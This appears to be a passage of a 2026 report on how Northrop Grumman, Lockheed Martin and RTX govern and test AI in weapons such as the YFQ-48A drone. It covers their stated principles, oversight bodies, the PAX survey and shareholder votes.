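In its January 2026 annual filing, Northrop Grumman warns that its products "cannot be tested and proven in all situations" and may have unforeseen problems that "result in loss of life or property". The warning covers everything from satellites to ammunition, and companies include such passages partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Still, the warning is more realistic than Desai's promise. The two are consistent only if the company releases AI once the remaining risk is small enough, in which case it needs to define how much risk is acceptable.

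In the filing, the company also warns that its business may suffer if it can't integrate AI "in a cost-effective, efficient, compliant and responsible manner", and that improper use could lead to data breaches and harm its reputation. It lists new AI regulation as a risk that could raise costs or slow delivery. Its examples of product failure include lost aircraft and unintended explosions, but no AI error such as a misidentified target.

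The government prohibits the company from publicly discussing details of classified programs, so the company is not always free to publish test results. That restriction is a weaker explanation for its silence about test results for a drone that it paid for itself and has publicized heavily.

### The first flight of the YFQ-48A

Northrop Grumman developed the YFQ-48A Talon Blue, a drone with an internal weapons bay, for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which is buying drones to fly alongside crewed fighters. In October 2026 the company announced the drone's first fully autonomous flight, in Mojave, California. The aircraft taxied, took off, maneuvered and landed, according to *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026). The company released no other details, according to *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48 Flies for the First Time*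 (D'Urso, 2026), so outsiders don't know whether anything went wrong or whether someone on the ground could have taken over.

Somewhat more is public about the earlier tests. In May 2026 the drone completed autonomous taxi tests, and a company video showed it being followed by a pickup truck, probably carrying safety observers, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-48A Talon Blue Completes Autonomous Taxi Tests* (2026). The company tests its autonomy software on another aircraft, the Talon IQ testbed (formerly Beacon). It carries a safety pilot and can switch between piloted and autonomous flight, a company director told Cushman (*AFA 2025*, 2025).

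The testbed made its eighth mission autonomy flight on April 15, 2026. A test pilot took it to altitude and then handed control to the company's Prism software (McDonald, 2026, *Northrop Grumman completes eighth mission autonomy test flight, proving mid-flight software swap*). During the three-hour flight, Prism loaded combat air patrol functions from two other companies, Accelint and Applied Intuition. In its announcement, published in EDR Magazine as *Northrop Grumman’s Talon IQ swaps autonomy skills in flight* (2026), the company claims that such flights give "confidence that autonomy software is ready" for Talon Blue.

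Even if all eight flights went perfectly and counted as independent trials, they alone would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 31 percent per flight. One perfect flight would show only that the rate is below 95 percent. Simulations and ground tests may have supplied much stronger evidence, but outsiders haven't seen the results. Swapping software requires more testing, because a function that behaves well on its own may behave differently in combination with Prism. Northrop Grumman's *Talon IQ* lists six partner companies whose technology can go into the testbed.

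The company also cites more than 500,000 hours of autonomous flight. In Breaking Defense's sponsored interview *Project Talon Portfolio puts mission autonomy at the center of future CCA* (2026), Craig Woolston, the vice president responsible for the drone, pointed to Triton and Global Hawk as earlier autonomous aircraft. Both are large surveillance aircraft, so their record is useful evidence about automatic flight and navigation but much weaker evidence about a combat drone that must choose tactics under attack.

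The company calls the new drone's October flight "fully autonomous", while the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force designates Northrop Grumman’s Talon prototype as YFQ-48A* describes a "semi-autonomous prototype aircraft". These labels seem to conflict but may be compatible, since an aircraft can fly without a pilot and still leave decisions about weapons to a person. Woolston said that fully autonomous aircraft "perceive, decide, and act" without continuous human input. Operators set goals and limits, and the system works out the tactics.

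But on its *Autonomy* page, the company promises a "human on the loop" approach in which oversight "ensures that all autonomous decisions are vetted". A human on the loop usually supervises a system and can step in, without approving each action. If "vetted" means that a person checks every decision before it takes effect, the aircraft can't act as Woolston describes, especially where continuous control is, in his words, "impractical or impossible". The company may mean that people vet only critical decisions, such as whether to fire, but then it should list them.

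According to an earlier sponsored interview, Breaking Defense's *Operations in contested environments demand collaborative autonomy between crewed and uncrewed aircraft* (2023), removing the human from the loop depends on AI that people can trust to take specific actions "every time" certain scenarios occur. Testing can support such trust but can't prove that a system will take those actions every time. Woolston listed certifying AI-driven systems for safety and reliability among the industry's remaining challenges.

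When Stassis wrote, the Air Force had not given Northrop Grumman a contract to produce these drones, but it had picked the company as one of six suppliers competing to provide the drones' autonomy software. It aims to choose a winner by summer 2027. The competition could let the Air Force compare Prism directly with its rivals, though the public may never see the results.

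## How the approach compares with other large defense contractors

Outsiders can compare only what defense contractors publish about their AI, though the Air Force can test rival companies' autonomy software side by side. Lockheed Martin and RTX, the parent company of the missile maker Raytheon, sell to the same customer as Northrop Grumman, and all three described their oversight of AI to shareholders in 2026. Northrop Grumman discloses more about its principles than RTX does, while Lockheed Martin is clearest about who is responsible. There appear to be no public test results or outside audits showing whether the AI at any of the three follows the company's principles.

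### Five questions for three companies

Most of the answers below come from the 2026 proxy statements that Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and RTX sent to shareholders before their annual votes. Lockheed Martin describes its development platform on a web page, *Pioneer Innovative Products*, last updated in May 2026. "Nothing found" means that searches turned up no public text, though the company may have an internal one.

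| Question | Northrop Grumman | Lockheed Martin | RTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own AI principles, or the customer's? | Its own five, with a claim of alignment with DoD's (February and April 2026) | DoD's five, adopted unchanged (2026) | Has "AI ethical use principles" (2026), but nothing found of their text |
| A development or testing process? | Staff accounts of data, testing and monitoring (from 2021), plus reviews of AI uses (April 2026) | A shared platform for training, deploying and maintaining models (May 2026) | A risk framework with incident response (2026), but nothing found on how it builds or tests AI |
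| A responsible officer or board committee? | Full board, with an internal AI governance board below it (April 2026). No responsible officer found | Full board and two senior vice presidents (2026) | The board's Governance Committee (2026). "Responsible leaders" have no public names or titles |
| Any use or degree of autonomy ruled out? | Nothing found in current documents | Nothing found | Nothing found |
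| Test results or outside audits of AI? | Nothing found beyond announcements of test flights | Nothing found | Nothing found |

Northrop Grumman also competes with Boeing, General Dynamics and L3Harris. The table leaves out these three companies and the European firms BAE Systems and Thales because their current AI policies were not checked for this report. The only evidence on them in this report comes from outside surveys, most of it from 2019.

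### Borrowed principles and home-made ones

Lockheed Martin uses DoD's five terms unchanged: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In a sponsored Axios interview, *The defense sector is getting a speed boost from AI, experts say*, a Lockheed Martin executive said the company was proud to be "one of the first companies" to adopt them. The five terms were still on its website in May 2026, four months after Secretary Hegseth redefined responsible AI without them.

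Lockheed Martin's use of DoD's five words helps outsiders, because DoD published a definition of each. But DoD's definition of *responsible* puts a duty only on DoD personnel, so Lockheed Martin has to decide what the word requires of its own engineers. Its proxy statement lists the five words without explaining them.

Northrop Grumman does explain its principles to shareholders, and most of the explanations are narrower than the headings suggest:

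- **Human-centered** means "meaningful human oversight and control" over AI systems, in order "to confirm they perform to our standards". The stated purpose is quality control, and the sentence doesn't mention decisions to use force.
- **Secure** means protecting company, employee and customer data. The company's older promise, "protected against threats", was broader.
- **Accountable** means that the company seeks to document its AI thoroughly enough to meet "applicable standards and requirements". This brings back part of DoD's *traceable*. How much the company must document depends on what the customer asks for.
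- **Robust** means designing and testing for accuracy, and managing risks. Accuracy is a weaker standard than robustness in the usual sense, since software can be accurate on clear images and useless in smoke.
- **Ethical** means working with "various stakeholders" to deal with possible ethical issues before deployment. The sentence doesn't mention bias, so little of DoD's *equitable* is left in it.

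These definitions, which the company gave its shareholders in a proxy statement, would suit an office chatbot at least as well as a weapon. A proxy statement has little room for engineering detail, and the company may have fuller definitions in its internal policies.

RTX's principles are in its Responsible AI Corporate Policy, which apparently isn't public. *Our responsibility*, the company's web page for public policies and reports, includes a human rights policy and a statement on conflict minerals but no AI policy. The *Code of Conduct* (2025) doesn't mention AI either. It tells employees that "Just because we can do something doesn't mean we should", but its human rights section covers working conditions and sourcing, not the effects of weapons.

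Lockheed Martin describes its policy on the ethical development and use of AI as internal, and no public copy of Northrop Grumman's AI policies has been found. So the detailed rules are not public at any of the three companies, and the main difference is how much of a summary each publishes.

### Who reviews the AI in a weapon

Northrop Grumman's proxy statement comes closer than its earlier publications to identifying who might stop a risky AI product. An "enterprise-level AI governance board" reviews high-risk uses. Separate "sector-level processes" cover mission applications, presumably the AI in products such as aircraft and radars.

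A targeting aid is a mission application and, by any ordinary standard, high risk. The company doesn't say whether the governance board would review such a system in addition to its sector. If not, a tool for screening job applicants might get a more independent review than software that helps choose targets. Sector staff have the expertise and security clearances to judge a weapon, but they also have a delivery schedule to meet. The proxy statement doesn't define "high risk" or say whether the governance board can overrule a sector.

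Lockheed Martin describes a single line of review. Its AI Ethics Subcommittee meets monthly to oversee the design, development, deployment and use of AI, and reports quarterly to an executive steering committee. The company's website describes an "Ethics Advisory Committee" under the same steering committee, with members from every business area. This is probably the same body. The word "advisory" suggests that the committee cannot block a product on its own.

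Lockheed Martin makes two senior vice presidents, one for technology and one for ethics, responsible for the ethical use of AI, so someone outside engineering formally shares the responsibility. At Northrop Grumman, the chief information and digital officer reports to the board on AI, and the chief technology officer briefs the board's Policy Committee on AI trends. The company says it assigns a senior executive to each significant risk, so one is probably responsible for AI, but its passage on AI doesn't identify that person.

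At RTX, the board's Governance and Public Policy Committee, which met five times in 2025, oversees AI along with product safety and human rights. The AI policy it reviews covers incident response, which the other two companies don't address in their AI passages. This is a strength of the written policy, since some faults will appear only after a system enters service.

But RTX writes mainly about its employees' use of AI "in our business and operations" and about AI tools that speed up product development. It is unclear whether the policy also governs AI inside a missile. A fault in that AI might instead fall under RTX's product safety program, which requires immediate reports to the same committee after certain serious incidents.

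All three boards have some access to secret work. Northrop Grumman requires every director to obtain a top secret clearance within 12 months, and the full board oversees restricted programs. Lockheed Martin discusses AI risks in classified programs with a dedicated board committee, and RTX has a similar committee for classified business. These directors can ask for test results that the public does not see. However, their job is to look after the company and its shareholders, so they are not outside auditors.

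Northrop Grumman's 2025 bonus plan gave executives non-financial targets for quality, customer satisfaction, inclusion and the environment. It had no target for AI, though a faulty AI product could presumably hurt quality and customer satisfaction. Lockheed Martin links some executive pay to the safety of its products and services, according to its *Sustainability Governance*.

### Goals that measure activity

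Lockheed Martin has a public AI goal of bringing all new projects into its "AI Factory", a shared platform on which teams train, deploy and maintain models. The approach resembles Northrop Grumman's plan to build AI checks into DevSecOps. A common platform can run the same tests on every project and keep the records in one place. But the goal measures only how many projects use the platform, so a project could count toward it and still produce a model that fails in the field. Lockheed Martin doesn't say on its web page how close it is to the goal.

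The companies take a similar approach to training. Lockheed Martin reports that it met a goal of training AI developers in engineering methods for applying the ethical principles. After a 2022 internal assessment identified AI as an emerging compliance risk, it added AI ethics to its code of conduct and developed a "consent-to-use" training program. Northrop Grumman requires all employees to complete AI training every year. Attendance is easy to count, but it is a weaker measure than others, such as the number of serious faults reviewers caught before release, which would be more embarrassing to publish.

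Northrop Grumman's staff have written in more detail about how to build and check AI than Lockheed Martin has on its web pages. Their writing covers data provenance and the need to retest after every change. This detail helps a reader judge whether the company understands the problems, but it doesn't show that its systems are more reliable than its competitors'.

### What arms makers told PAX

None of the current documents bans any use of AI, but some arms makers have described limits when outsiders asked. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019) reports on a survey by PAX, a Dutch peace organization that works for a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons. PAX sent a short questionnaire to 50 companies, chosen for the size of their military sales or for products relevant to autonomy. It then ranked them on whether they were developing relevant technology, whether they worked on increasingly autonomous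 weapons, and whether they had committed not to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

PAX rated four companies "best practice", 16 "medium concern" and 30 "high concern". Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Raytheon, now part of RTX, were in the high-concern group. PAX found no clear policy at these companies on keeping meaningful human control over autonomous weapons.

Northrop Grumman seems to have told PAX, in reply to its survey, that it was not working on weapons able to "select and attack targets without meaningful human control." This attribution is based on the order of the replies in the survey's table and isn't certain. If it is right, the reply was a clearer statement about weapons than anything in the company's 2026 principles. But it described only current work, which the company could change without breaking a promise. PAX noted next to the reply that the company had no policy specifically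 on the subject.

BAE Systems supported its "customers' view that there needs to be human input over the use of force", which leaves customers to set the standard. Thales said it was working on AI "where humans always remain in control". The table appears to record no position for General Dynamics or L3Harris.

Another company reported a policy against developing "any system capable of firing a weapon without human intervention". A large missile maker would find such a rule hard to follow. Raytheon's products in the survey include SeaRAM and Patriot, which defend against incoming missiles and may have only seconds to react. A more practical rule might exempt defensive systems that a person supervises, just as DoD's directive on autonomous weapons exempts them from its senior review.

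The ranking is a weak measure of conduct. A company with a strict internal policy could land in the high-concern group by ignoring the questionnaire, and another could reach "best practice" by explaining how it ensured human control. The survey also came out in November 2019, three months before DoD adopted its principles, so it doesn't show where the companies stand now. It is still useful for the companies' replies, because they are about weapons, while current statements are mostly about AI in general.

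PAX's later report *Invested in War* (2026) covers weapons in general and looks at sales as well as policies. It found that General Dynamics, RTX and three European companies acknowledge the human rights risks of their military sales and describe procedures for assessing them, but that all five kept supplying weapons to countries where PAX saw such risks. This is a good reason not to treat a written policy as evidence of restraint. It doesn't prove that the policies had no effect, since companies seldom announce the sales they turn down.

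### What shareholders voted on

Investors could demand more information, but Northrop Grumman's 2026 ballot had no proposal on AI or weapons. The only shareholder proposal was for an independent board chair, which matters for AI only indirectly, because the chair leads the board that oversees AI governance. Kathy Warden is chair, chief executive and president, and the board recommended a vote against the change. Shareholders rejected it on May 20. Of the votes cast for or against, about 21 percent were in favor (Northrop Grumman, 2026). Lockheed Martin (2026) reported about 36 percent support for a similar proposal.

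Although there was no AI proposal, Northrop Grumman lists both AI and human rights among the topics it discussed with shareholders in 2025.

Companies can also keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. ICCR's *Vote No Against RTX Corporation RTX Governance Committee Robert Work* (2026), a letter circulated by a coalition of faith-based and other investors, accuses RTX of excluding its author's proposal for an independent chair, an idea that won 43 percent support at RTX in 2023. The letter, which gives only one side's account, claims that RTX took advantage of a suspension of the Securities and Exchange Commission's review process, in which staff normally consider whether a company may exclude a proposal.

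RTX has faced requests closer to the subject of military AI. One asked its board to publish a human rights impact assessment of "high-risk products and services", including products used in conflict areas. The text appears in *Human Rights Impact Assessment at RTX Corporation*, a page from the investor network PRI. An earlier proposal asked how the company finds and prevents human rights harm, but PRI's *Human Rights Due Diligence at Raytheon Company* lists it as omitted from the ballot. Either report could have covered autonomous weapons, though the requests were about weapons in general.

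### Who should set the limits

The defense industry's usual position is that governments, not suppliers, should decide how weapons are used. Lockheed Martin relies on this position in its proxy statement, telling shareholders that the US executive branch reviews and approves its international military sales, that Congress oversees them, and that the review covers the risk of human rights abuses. The company describes its own checks as "guided by U.S. Government laws, regulations and policies".

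The case for this is strong for decisions in war. An elected government answers to voters and courts for its use of force, and it has intelligence that a manufacturer lacks. If every supplier imposed its own conditions, a commander might have to check the contract before choosing a weapon. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, which bars suppliers from secretly disabling military AI, reflects the same concern. Arms companies have also argued that giving them separate duties could undermine confidence in governments' export licensing.

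Most of the companies that responded to Amnesty International's *Arms companies failing to address human rights risks* (2019) made the licensing argument. Amnesty's Patrick Wilcken replied that regulation doesn't exempt a company from its own checks, especially when "licence decisions have been shown to be flawed". BAE Systems called Amnesty's conclusions "false and misleading" and pointed to its own policy on which sales to accept. Critics also cite the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should respect human rights whether or not governments meet their own obligations. *Human Rights Due Diligence Within the Arms Industry* (Baydas, 2025) applies these principles to arms makers. The principles are not a treaty, so a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring them.

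Licensing is a weak answer for Northrop Grumman in particular, because export controls apply to foreign sales and the US government buys most of what the company sells. For those sales, the government is both buyer and reviewer. The company also makes some decisions itself rather than leaving them to the government, such as refusing to make cluster munitions.

The industry's argument is even weaker for design. An engineer might set vehicle-detection software to flag anything it rates at least 60 percent likely to be a missile launcher. Raising the threshold to 90 percent would make the software flag fewer buses by mistake but miss more launchers. If the government doesn't specify the threshold in the contract, the supplier chooses it before any commander sees the system.
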